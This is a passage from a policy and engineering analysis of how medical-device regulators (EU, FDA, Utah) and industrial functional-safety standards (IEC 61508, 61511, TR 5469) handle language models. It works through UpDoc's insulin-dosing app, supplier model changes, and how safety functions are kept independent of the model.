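According to AAMI, many incidents in the field involve service or maintenance, including inappropriate updates. IEC 62304 therefore gives maintenance the same importance as development. A device company normally decides when its software changes, but when the software uses a model on a supplier's servers, the supplier shares that decision. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that a large enough shift in the model's behaviour may require the company to reassess the product or notify the regulator.

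Auditors disagree about whether a medical device may use a language model run by an outside supplier. OpenRegulatory's *Can You Use the OpenAI API In Your Medical Device?* (2025) describes a consultant's informal conversations with them. For earlier machine-learning devices, auditors wanted the weights frozen and treated every change to them as a new release. A senior person at a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU country to assess devices, regarded outside models as a serious problem because the supplier might change the weights, shorten the answers when its servers were busy, or end the contract. Other auditors later said that an outside model was like any other software library, which may also stop being maintained, and recommended heavy logging and monitoring.

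Suppliers have reduced the first risk by offering dated versions that they promise not to change. But they also retire old versions, perhaps within two years, and a device may stay in use for much longer. When a supplier retires a version, the device maker has to move to a new model and repeat its tests on the supplier's schedule.

A company that runs a downloadable model on its own computers controls all of this. OpenRegulatory objects that such models tend to perform worse than the best commercial ones, so patients could be worse off with the device that is easier to control. The objection is strongest for diagnosis, where a better model may find a disease that a weaker one misses. It is weaker for reading out glucose figures, which a modest model can do and ordinary code can do better. Before deciding, a company could learn more by measuring the difference on its own task than from the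 general arguments of either group of auditors.

The model's instructions and the documents it retrieves should be under the same change control as its weights, and the company should repeat a fixed set of tests after each change. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, repeating the tests every night would also reveal some unannounced changes.

Monitoring after sale is needed to catch problems that the tests missed. Participants in the MHRA workshop wanted manufacturers to track the model, its instructions and clinical outcomes together. They suggested that clinicians could act as "smoke detectors", since patients may not notice when a product goes beyond its intended purpose. But clinicians are likely to miss omissions, and routine sampling is slow to find rare errors. If the rate of dangerous errors rises to one in 1,000 and experts review 300 outputs a month, they have only a 26 percent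 chance of seeing one in the first month.

### European law

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and its Rule 11 covers software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other software is in class I, where the manufacturer can usually declare compliance itself. A notified body has to assess devices in class IIa and above. A separate rule puts closed-loop systems that treat patients in class III, so an insulin pump run by a language model would face the strictest assessment.

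These legal classes are easy to confuse with IEC 62304's classes A, B and C. Rule 11 sets the legal class by how badly the decision could harm a patient, so a gate that moves a dosing model from class C to class B generally doesn't lower its legal class, and the notified body remains involved.

The classification of summarisers is again uncertain. A doctor may well use a summary to choose a treatment, which suggests class IIa or higher, but a manufacturer can argue that the tool only produces paperwork. In Citeline's *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn*, Hugh Harvey of the consultancy Hardian Health notes that the EU has issued no rules that define these products. The studies of omissions support the higher classification, since an allergy missing from a summary can change a prescription however the manufacturer describes the product.

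Products that use language models can qualify for higher classes. In 2025, Prof. Valmed, a German product that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions, obtained a CE mark in class IIb. A CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law, backed in this class by a notified body's certificate. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the United States has cleared a product that talks to patients, and its maker, UpDoc, announced the clearance in June 2026.

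The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. If device law requires a notified body to assess an AI device, the Act classes the device as high-risk and requires risk management, control of training data, logging and human oversight. These duties were due to start for such devices in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). High-risk duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, which gives device companies an extra year. For uses that the Act lists individually, such as triage of emergency patients, they start on 2 December 2027.

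A class I scribe needs no notified body, so it avoids the high-risk duties that come with one. That gives manufacturers another reason to describe a summariser as a paperwork tool. The delay does not affect the Medical Devices Regulation, whose documentation and post-sale monitoring requirements are already binding, as Mirto and colleagues point out.

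## What American regulators have authorised and proposed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the country. It reviews most moderate-risk devices through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. On 23 December 2025, the FDA used 510(k) to clear UpDoc, an insulin app that talks to patients.

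UpDoc's maker announced on 25 June 2026 that the FDA had cleared the product. According to McGuireWoods, the company described it as the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models. The FDA's published documents on UpDoc never mention a language model. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, cites 2024 press reports that UpDoc used several models, including GPT-4, but notes that the public record identifies no model, version or set of instructions. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, wrote after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The company's description and MedTech Dive's statement could both be true if the FDA reviewed UpDoc mainly as a dose calculator and treated conversation as a way of entering data.

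### What the FDA cleared

UpDoc is prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. In the summary attached to its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) describes a website for doctors, a phone app for patients and a cloud program made up of a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. Patients can speak or type to the Conversation Service to report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and the insulin they have taken. The cloud program, presumably its Clinical Service, then computes the next dose from the doctor's settings.

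The predicate is Hygieia's d-Nav, which also calculates insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients type their readings into d-Nav or link a glucose meter. Both products come under a regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value calculators", which now also covers drug dose calculators. Innolitics notes that this regulation lacks the detailed list of controls found in many newer ones. A device with no suitable predicate would have needed the De Novo route instead.

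The doctor chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. No adjustment may exceed 20 percent unless the doctor decides otherwise. Increases must be at least 3 to 10 days apart, depending on the insulin. Decreases can happen daily, but repeated decreases prompt a review by the doctor. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

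The company tested the software under IEC 62304 and assessed its cybersecurity and usability, but did no clinical testing. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, patients and clinicians in the usability studies could perform all the critical tasks safely. The FDA published no figure for how often the Conversation Service records something the patient did not say.

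Innolitics traces the product to a randomised trial at Stanford of voice-based AI for managing insulin prescriptions. That trial ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it could not have tested the models that UpDoc reportedly adopted. The lack of a new trial is easier to defend for the dose calculation, which follows the doctor's plan, than for the conversation. Patients could not speak their readings to d-Nav, so the product's equivalence to d-Nav is little evidence about whether it mishears them.

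### A misheard but plausible reading

American meters show blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and 18 mg/dL equals 1 mmol/L. Suppose a patient takes 40 units of long-acting insulin a day and has a target range of 80 to 130 mg/dL. The doctor's rule, invented for illustration, is to average three morning readings and raise the dose by 10 percent if the average is above 130.

The patient's readings are 124, 127 and 115. Their average is 122, so the dose should stay at 40 units. But on the third morning the patient says "one fifteen" and the Conversation Service records 150. The average becomes 133.7, and the program follows the doctor's rule exactly and raises the dose to 44 units. A check for implausible readings would not catch the error, because 150 is ordinary for someone with diabetes. The 20 percent limit would not catch it either, because the increase is only 10 percent.

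Averaging reduces the effect of some of these errors. If the other two readings had been 110 and 112, the false 150 would have raised the average only to 124, and the dose would not have changed. A single 10 percent increase is also unlikely to cause serious harm. Repeated errors are more dangerous, and they are likely if the cause is the patient's accent or a noisy kitchen. With increases of 20 percent every three days, the most the default settings could allow, 40 units would become 69 in nine days. The 20 percent limit applies to each step, so only the doctor's maximum dose limits the total.

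The dose would probably not rise that far. The patient's real blood sugar would fall, changing the numbers they read out, and they might report feeling shaky. UpDoc should then lower the dose or lock. The symptom lock is independent of the dose calculation, but if the patient reports the shakiness aloud, it relies on the same Conversation Service that misheard the readings.

The language model is inside the decision loop because what it records changes how much insulin the patient injects. It resembles a summariser, except that a program reads its summary. It may also affect the dose when it delivers new instructions, which patients can receive by voice or chat. If the model said "44 units" when the program had calculated 40, it would cause the same overdose even if nothing had been misheard. The app also displays the current instructions, so a careful patient could notice the error.

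UpDoc's design only partly satisfies the weak form of the thesis, which keeps language models out of the safety function. The maximum dose and the limit on each dose change apply regardless of what the model records. But a maximum set high enough for the patient's future needs may be far too much insulin today, and the protection against that depends on readings and symptoms that the model may have collected.

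### What confirmation or a meter link would add

Before using a spoken reading, the app could show "150" and ask the patient to confirm it. If the service misheard one reading in 200 and patients caught 90 percent of the errors, one reading in 2,000 would still be wrong. These rates are illustrative. Patients are well placed to do this check because comparing a number with their meter is much easier than judging a diagnosis, though after a few weeks of correct readings they may start tapping "yes" without looking. Ordinary code should display the stored number, because a model writing the confirmation message could show 115 while the program used 150.

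A direct link to the meter is better because the reading never passes through the conversation. UpDoc offers this as an option, by Bluetooth, for meters and continuous glucose monitors. The link does not protect the other information a patient gives in conversation. If a patient says they missed last night's injection but the service records that they took it, the program may treat a correct high blood sugar reading as a sign that the dose is too low.

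The FDA's documents establish some of these safeguards. Others are inferences about what a careful design would include, and UpDoc may not have them.

| Safeguard | Basis |
|---|---|
| The doctor sets the dosing rule, target and maximum dose | FDA documents |
| No dose change above 20 percent | FDA documents; the doctor can alter the limit |
| A lock when the patient reports an unlisted symptom | FDA documents |
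| A direct link to a glucose meter | FDA documents; optional |
| Confirmation of each spoken reading | Inference; Innolitics also assumes some form of confirmation |
| Rejection of impossible readings | Inference |
| Ordinary code copies the dose into the spoken or typed instructions | Inference |
| A fixed version of the language model | Inference |

### Changes that need no new clearance

The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, a list of changes that UpDoc's maker can introduce without a new submission. It allows new default settings, more types of insulin, additional dosing features, interface changes and other ways of entering data. Every change must pass all planned software tests and leave the dosing logic deterministic. Data imported from another source must exactly match what the patient would have entered by hand.

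Some of these changes could affect the risk from mishearing even though the dosing logic stays fixed. The company may change how many readings the program averages. In the example above, changing from three readings to one would let a false 150 raise the dose every time. The company may also add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and a speech system that rarely mishears English numbers could do worse in another language. The plan requires reviews by clinical experts and usability tests in proportion to the risk, which could catch such problems if the testers look for them.

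None of the listed categories mentions replacing the language model. Under the clearance letter, a change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company would have to judge whether a new model could have that effect, and to judge well it would need to have measured how often the old and new models misrecord what patients tell them.

### The FDA's two axes

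On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI includes language models. The agency states on its page for the paper that the document is not guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Guidance may take years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only several years later, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

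The paper proposes judging each function of a device on two axes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first axis, how independently the software acts, as having four levels:

- It gives non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It directs someone towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
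- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts fully autonomously.

The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, and software that advises a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, though both only provide information. The second axis can also outweigh the first among autonomous systems. The FDA considers it less risky for software to prescribe antibiotics for confirmed strep throat than to start clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

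The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it count as less directive. The agency would also examine realistic conversations from start to finish, because a chat that begins with general information can end by telling the patient what to do. It would consider software that sent every patient to the emergency department harmful.

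Judging from the FDA's descriptions, the six positions a language model can hold fit the first axis roughly as follows.

| Position | Place on the first axis | Consequence of an error in insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering tool | None, because the model is not part of the finished device | Depends on whether engineers catch the error |
| Summariser | Non-directive information | Serious if it hides low readings |
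| Adviser | Directs an action | Serious if the patient injects the suggested dose |
| Proposer | Supervised action if a clinician oversees it, otherwise autonomous | Limited if the gate blocks every dangerous dose |
| Controller | Usually autonomous | Severe unless something else can stop an overdose |
| Safety function | Autonomous | Severe |

The second axis covers how much depends on the model's output, which the list of positions leaves out. The first axis distinguishes between action with and without a supervising clinician but has no separate category for a verified gate. A pump that rejects every dangerous dose and one that delivers whatever the model proposes could therefore both count as autonomous. A manufacturer could try to get credit for the gate on the second axis by showing that a wrong proposal never reaches the patient.

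UpDoc is also hard to place. If the relevant function is collecting readings, the model provides non-directive information. If it is the whole device, the output is an insulin instruction, which the FDA ranks high. The second interpretation fits the paper better, because the FDA wants to evaluate the finished device and not the underlying model alone. But it would place UpDoc with an app whose language model generated the dose itself, and only the evidence about each product would distinguish them.

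Covington also notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence it would expect for each part of the grid or how the grid relates to the existing device classes I to III, and that the paper does not settle which functions count as medical devices.

### Testing before sale

A company cannot test every conversation a patient might have with a generative device. Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA's view that methods for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit such devices. The agency's alternative is inspired by how physicians train and qualify. The company would first run a broad set of benchmark tests on the device, then confirm its performance in more realistic clinical settings.

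According to Innolitics, the benchmarks would cover ten elements. Three concern safety, such as recognising an emergency and staying within the intended use when someone tries to manipulate the model. Four concern clinical skill, including calculating doses, converting units and spotting implausible values. Two test whether performance holds up across repeated runs, rewordings and different groups of patients, including people with different accents. The last is for AI agents, which should detect tool failures and ask a person before doing anything irreversible.

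For an app like UpDoc, the test across accents may reveal more than the test of dose calculations. Fixed code can calculate a dose correctly, but it cannot recognise that a patient said "one fifteen". A company could have people with many accents read numbers aloud, then compare the stored values with the script. Reporting only an average could hide a high error rate in one small group among thousands of correct readings.

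The paper lists five ways to confirm a device's performance, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. running it on records of real cases
2. running it alongside normal care while hiding its output from the people giving that care
3. having it talk to trained actors
4. having clinicians judge its output on real cases
5. studying it prospectively, sometimes in a randomised trial

The second, called shadow deployment, takes its inputs from real use, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of simulated tests. If seeing the hidden output could have changed what patients said next, the company would have to rerun the tests or justify keeping the result. The FDA asks how large such studies should be and suggests comparing open-ended answers with those of a median clinician or the consensus of a panel.

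The comparison with medical training has limits because, as Rabanser and colleagues found, AI agents often fail at tasks they have completed before. The FDA's tests of repeated runs and rewordings would help measure this inconsistency, but they would not give a failure rate for ordinary use unless the mix of test cases matched that use.

The paper would also let a language model grade the answers, provided the model was as independent as a human expert would have to be. Innolitics, which has long advocated this, argues that experts could mark 1,000 reports and leave a model to judge the rest. This would work for checking whether a report contains a particular finding. It is riskier for detecting omissions, which Fox's team found model judges often miss. A small sample marked by experts may also contain too few rare errors to show how many the model misses.

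### Monitoring after sale

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring once patients are using a device. The company could repeat its benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for changes in inputs or performance. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, thinks this would be better for both companies and regulators. A study before sale covers one version of a product in one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lower costs before sale would also benefit Innolitics' clients.

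Its point about unpredictable failures is sound, but monitoring finds such failures only after patients have encountered them, and reviews of samples are slow to find rare errors. That may be tolerable for an app that explains what fasting means before a blood test, but it is much less so for one that changes insulin doses.

Reviewers also need evidence that can expose a mishearing. A clinician who reads UpDoc's stored record sees a reading of 150 and a dose increase that follows the rule, but cannot tell whether the reading was misheard without the sound recording or the meter's own data. Linking a sample of patients' meters and comparing the measurements with what those patients said would reveal mishearing much more reliably than reading more records.

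The FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the ideas for monitoring after sale may require new legal powers, whereas those for testing before sale appear to fit existing procedures. If so, the FDA should be careful about relaxing its testing requirements before it can enforce monitoring.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot programme, announced in December 2025, already puts a limited version of this exchange into practice. It is not specific to generative AI, and is open to makers of digital health devices for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Those the FDA selects can offer a device to Medicare patients before the agency has authorised it, while they collect and report data on the results. Because participants agree to gather data from the start, the programme could provide better evidence than ordinary sales would, but patients receive the device before the usual review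 is complete.

### When the supplier changes the model

Device companies often build on someone else's language model. The FDA would hold the device company responsible for evaluating the finished product, and asks what contracts and technical controls would help the company detect and respond to changes in the model. The company could rerun the original benchmarks after every update. Innolitics has proposed a nightly test to catch changes that the supplier did not announce.

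A nightly test would soon detect a general decline but might miss a rare fault. If an update caused the model to misrecord one spoken reading in 1,000, a test with 200 readings would miss the problem on about four nights out of five. A contract that fixes the model version and requires the supplier to give notice of any change is therefore better protection, and the nightly test can help check that the supplier has complied.

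The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file in which the supplier could confidentially describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its commitments about updates. Device companies could refer to the file with the supplier's permission, and it could provide some of the documentation needed under IEC 62304 for third-party software. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's concern that patients may lack the expertise to recognise a model's errors. A master file would not address that concern. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a large AI company that earns little from medical devices might see no reason to take part.

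### The replies

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. It received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. Without these, it argues, two companies could classify similar products differently. It also fears that small differences in classification could lead to large differences in regulation, and that companies would then design devices around the category boundaries instead of the risks. The Chamber would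 use the axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but not to determine its legal class.

The Chamber also objects to evaluating a device's general "competency", a term that might imply human-like abilities. It prefers tests of specific tasks under the conditions of intended use. Safety engineers ask for something close to this, and such tests are better support for any claim about a failure rate. Broad benchmarks remain useful for finding weaknesses that nobody anticipated when specifying the task.

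Its third objection is to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. UpDoc offers some support for this. A patient with a glucose meter can check a recorded reading better than a doctor in another city, but may not know whether 44 units is a sensible dose. The FDA could therefore ask who can detect each kind of error, instead of making the same assumption about every product patients use.

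The Chamber wants regulators to count it in a device's favour when a qualified person reviews the output before a clinician acts on it. Healthcare providers have a reason to resist that burden. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The trials of automation bias support the providers. A company that claims lower risk because a doctor reviews the output should have to show how many errors doctors catch when they use its product.

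The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Almost everyone who commented could agree with that aim. The disagreements are about how to measure the risk and who should control it.

### Software that a clinician can check

Some language models that advise doctors need no FDA review. Since 2016, section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must use medical information to support a health professional's decisions about a patient, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

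UpDoc's patient app could not qualify for the exemption from review, because it gives instructions to patients. A language model that suggested the same insulin dose to a doctor might qualify if it displayed the patient's readings and the relevant guideline. American law can therefore require review of a fixed dosing rule that patients use, but not of a language model that advises their doctors.

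The exemption makes sense for a program that applies a published formula, since the doctor can repeat the calculation. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the reasons the model lists may not be what produced its recommendation. A doctor can still check whether the cited guideline supports the dose for this patient, which may be enough for safety even if it doesn't show how the model works.

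Doctors may not do this checking well, since many of the physicians in Chanda's study gave up a right answer when a cited source seemed to support the model's wrong one. The law requires that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but that doesn't show that they catch mistakes. In guidance issued in January 2026, the FDA also said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Doctors who see only one option have less to prompt them to think of another.

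The Chamber wants the FDA to apply these exclusions before it places any function on the two axes, and asks that the use of generative AI alone not determine whether software is a device. This follows the structure of the law. It also means that the discussion paper, even if it became binding policy, would not cover much of the advisory software that doctors use.

### Automated prescription renewal in Utah

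States regulate the practice of medicine, and Utah has used that power to let an AI system act without a doctor approving each decision. In January 2026, the state's Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Doctronic to try automatically renewing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system asks the patient questions and can renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The trial excludes controlled drugs such as opioids, and physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handles that class by itself.

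If the physicians found no dangerous errors in 250 independent renewals, and missed none, the company could claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1.2 percent of renewals contained such errors. That would be useful evidence, but rare combinations of illnesses might not appear among the first 250 patients, so the company would still know little about how safely the system handles them.

This is autonomous action on the FDA's first axis. Its consequences depend on the drug and the patient, and a late renewal can also do harm if someone runs out of medicine. Ordinary code can confirm that the drug is on the permitted list and that the dose has not changed, but not that the drug is still suitable. A patient whose kidneys have deteriorated since the last blood test may need a lower dose, and the system will detect this only if it requests a recent test or the patient knows to mention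 it.

Utah can relax its own rules on who may renew a prescription, but it cannot exempt a product from federal device law. Whether the FDA must review a prescription-renewal system depends on what the software does and what its maker intends it for.

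## How industrial safety standards apply

At most factories and chemical plants, the company has to justify its own safety measures, usually by following IEC 61508 or an industry-specific standard based on it. It does not need a regulator to clear each piece of control software, whereas the FDA clears medical devices.

### How IEC 61508 builds confidence in software

A draft of the first part of the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) states that engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failure. Under the draft, a company can still claim the target failure rate for a safety function if it has met all the standard's requirements, so the claim is based on how engineers developed the software.

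The requirements follow a safety lifecycle:

1. The company identifies the hazards and estimates the risks.
2. It sets overall safety requirements and divides them among safety functions and other measures, such as relief valves.
3. Engineers specify, design and build the safety functions.
4. They install the functions and validate them in the plant.
5. The company operates, maintains and modifies them until it shuts the plant down.

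Part 3 of the standard covers the software work in the third step. Under IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, developers start with a safety specification, then proceed through architecture, detailed design and code to module tests, integration tests and validation. They check the result of each stage against the one before.

For each stage, Part 3 lists techniques and grades them from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". The grades depend on the systematic capability the software needs, which is rated from 1 to 4 to match the safety integrity levels (SILs). Formal methods, which use mathematics to specify or prove what a program does, are recommended more strongly at the higher levels. A company may leave out a highly recommended technique, but it has to explain why.

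The row on AI in these tables is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and is listed among techniques for recovering from faults, such as retrying a failed operation. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* interprets the tables more broadly, as advising against AI above SIL 1, but the row does not settle whether AI may be used for other purposes.

### Which requirements a language model fails

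In January 2024, ISO and IEC published *Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report usually known as TR 5469. An annex comments on how each of Part 3's techniques applies to AI. It distinguishes the software that runs a neural network, such as mathematical libraries, from the trained network itself. The same distinction applies to language models.

| Part 3 requirement | Software that runs the model | The trained model |
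|---|---|---|
| Specify what the software must do for safety | Can comply | Can comply only for a narrow use |
| Use a suitable programming language and coding rules | Can comply | Fails, because nobody wrote the weights as code |
| Design small modules and trace each to a requirement | Can comply | Fails, because nobody can match weights to requirements |
| Analyse the code without running it, or prove it correct | Can comply in part | Fails, except perhaps for small parts |
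| Test the software as a black box, including statistically | Can comply | Can comply, within the limits of the tests |
| Work out what a change affects and retest it | Can comply | Needs a full retest, because a change may affect any answer |

A language model can pass the testing requirements and still fail the design requirements, and Part 3 calls for both. TR 5469 suggests adapting some of the design rules. For example, a limit on a module's size could count a network's nodes or layers instead of lines of code. Engineers could check that number, but the original limit is meant to keep each module small enough for a person to understand, and a network could meet the new limit without anyone understanding it.

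In a July 2025 message, *AI Hallucination Cases*, Peter Ladkin reported that none of his acquaintances working on the third edition saw how a deep neural network could meet Part 3. These are the views of people who help write the requirements, not a committee decision. Ladkin also counted more than 50 documentation requirements for code that conforms to Part 3. He was replying to Chambers, who had called the replacement of conventional code by language models "inexorable". Ladkin thought the word was misplaced because standards and licensing have governed safety-critical code for decades.

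### Proof by prior use

IEC 61508 also allows existing components to be accepted on their record, as "proven in use". The company must show that the earlier use was similar to the planned one and that somebody would have recorded any failures. According to IEC's notice for Part 7, the third edition revises this guidance. The draft of Part 1 for that edition also exempts simple systems with dependable field experience from some requirements, but a language model is not a simple system.

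A popular chatbot's billions of conversations are weak evidence that it would be reliable in a plant, because most have nothing to do with running one, many errors go unreported, and the supplier has changed the model along the way. A record of one fixed version doing one task would be much better evidence. Suppose 200 plants install the same model to detect a dangerous pressure rise, and each plant has such a rise once every two years. Together they provide 100 demands a year, so the 299 failure-free demands needed for SIL 2 would take about three years. The plants would need to keep their existing protection throughout, and the supplier might retire the version before the trial ended.

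### Process plants and the separate protection system

Refineries and chemical plants follow IEC 61511, which applies the same lifecycle to companies that design and run plants. It relies on IEC 61508 for requirements on developing new safety devices. IEC's 2026 set of the standard still contains the 2016 requirements, as amended in 2017, which predate today's language models.

The IEC 61511 term for the protection system is "safety instrumented system". Each of the system's functions combines sensors, a programmable safety controller and a shutdown valve or similar device, according to training slides from ISA (2024), an automation society.

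A company must either build its ordinary control system to the same standard as its protection system or keep the two separate and independent enough that a control failure cannot compromise the protection. Separation is usually cheaper because the company can change its control software without reassessing the protection system each time.

If a language model sets the target temperature of a chemical reactor, the safety trip that shuts the reactor down should have its own temperature sensor, safety controller and shutdown valve. The model should also be unable to change the trip limit or switch the trip off for maintenance. A shared sensor would be a weakness even if the model could not write to the safety controller. If the sensor read 20 degrees too low, the model would overheat the reactor and the trip would not detect it.

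### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by technology and by role. For class I technology, engineers can apply existing safety standards. For class II, they need additional methods to reduce the risk enough, and they can identify such methods. For class III, nobody knows of such methods. These classes are unrelated to the legal classes of medical devices.

The usage levels describe what the AI does. The six positions a language model can hold fit them approximately as follows.

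| Usage level | Role of the AI | Position of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | Safety function; controller, if nothing else prevents an accident |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | Summariser or adviser, if an operator's response is the protection |
| B1 and B2 | Used only in development; in B1 the finished function can decide automatically, in B2 it cannot | Engineering tool |
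| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Proposer, controller or adviser, with independent protection |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Summariser whose output does not influence the process |

TR 5469's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system. A language model that controls a reactor fits this description, because a bad temperature setting can trip the safety system.

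Existing standards are sufficient at level D, whatever the class. For class III technology at any other level, TR 5469 states that no adequate set of methods was known when it was published. This includes level C, so an independent trip does not by itself make a class III controller acceptable under the scheme. A company could try to reach level D by adding a conventional program that confines the model's temperature settings to a range that cannot cause a trip. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning while it runs.

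TR 5469 does not classify language models. Its examples show that a deep network can be class II even at level A1. In one example, cameras on a warehouse robot feed a network that estimates the distance to each point in view. Conventional software uses these distances to decide whether the robot must stop. Engineers can compare the network's estimates with measured distances, and existing standards for safety sensors define acceptable performance.

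A language model with a narrow, measurable task, such as extracting a valve number from a maintenance request, might qualify for class II. A model that summarises a plant's alarms looks more like class III, because engineers have no comparable way to measure what it omits.

### Ladkin's criticism of TR 5469

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that TR 5469 describes the wrong kind of system. The paper is about neural networks and explicitly excludes language models. Ladkin reads TR 5469 as dividing AI into a model that holds knowledge, which he calls an oracle, and an algorithm that queries the model to make a prediction.

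This description does not fit adaptive control, one of the earliest safety-related uses of neural networks. After a 1989 airliner accident in which the crew could steer only with the engines, NASA fitted an MD-11 with a network that turned the pilot's ordinary commands into changes in engine thrust. The network was part of the controller, not a source of answers for a conventional program, and a wrong command from it could have crashed the aircraft.

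Part of Ladkin's criticism seems to concern wording that differs from the published version. He quotes a passage about "an algorithm and a model", but the published version refers to a model and its parameters, which can also describe a neural controller. He also objects that the report does not define "model", but the published version defines "AI model". His broader point about control still has merit, because TR 5469 notes that its diagram of an AI system leaves out the feedback loops of systems "tightly bound into decision loops", and both of its worked examples concern perception.

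Ladkin proposes that engineers identify which questions a system will ask an oracle, then argue that the oracle's answers to those questions are accurate. An adaptive controller would have to be accurate for every input in its operating range. By this reasoning, a language model that answers one type of question about a plant is much easier to justify than one that accepts any question an operator types.

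### The third edition and ISO/IEC 22440

The successor to TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that protect an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. According to its scope statement, it applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning.

Part 1 will contain the requirements, Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. Work on Part 1 was registered in May 2024, according to its project notice, and comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. Ladkin described the project as much more detailed than TR 5469 and an attempt at greater rigour.

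The final votes on the general and software requirements in the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association expects the edition to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The 2025 draft of Part 1 used TR 5469's classes to define its scope. It applied on its own to class I software, but applied to class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It gave no way for class III software to comply, though a company could still claim a SIL for the hardware that runs it. IEC's summary of the final text confirms that the scope now addresses AI by technology class, but doesn't give the details. If the final text kept the draft's rule for class II software, companies with such software cannot fully apply the new edition until TS 22440 is finished.

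The new edition also makes two changes that matter for models bought from a supplier. It brings the rules for reusing existing software into Part 3 and extends them to the two highest levels of systematic capability. It adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change).

### A safety argument for a car that takes spoken commands

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (June 2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tried to write a safety argument for a language model that helps to control a car. They started from the claim that the feature is acceptably safe in a particular vehicle, then focused on one hazardous event, late steering, and two of its possible causes.

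The first cause is that the model does not do what the driver intends, which they treat as a failure of value alignment. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and the expected intent of the system. The carmaker would have to control this cause by choosing a suitable model, evaluating and adjusting it for driving, and adding safeguards around it. The second cause is delay, which the carmaker would need to control with fast enough computers, a fast enough model, and continued testing and monitoring.

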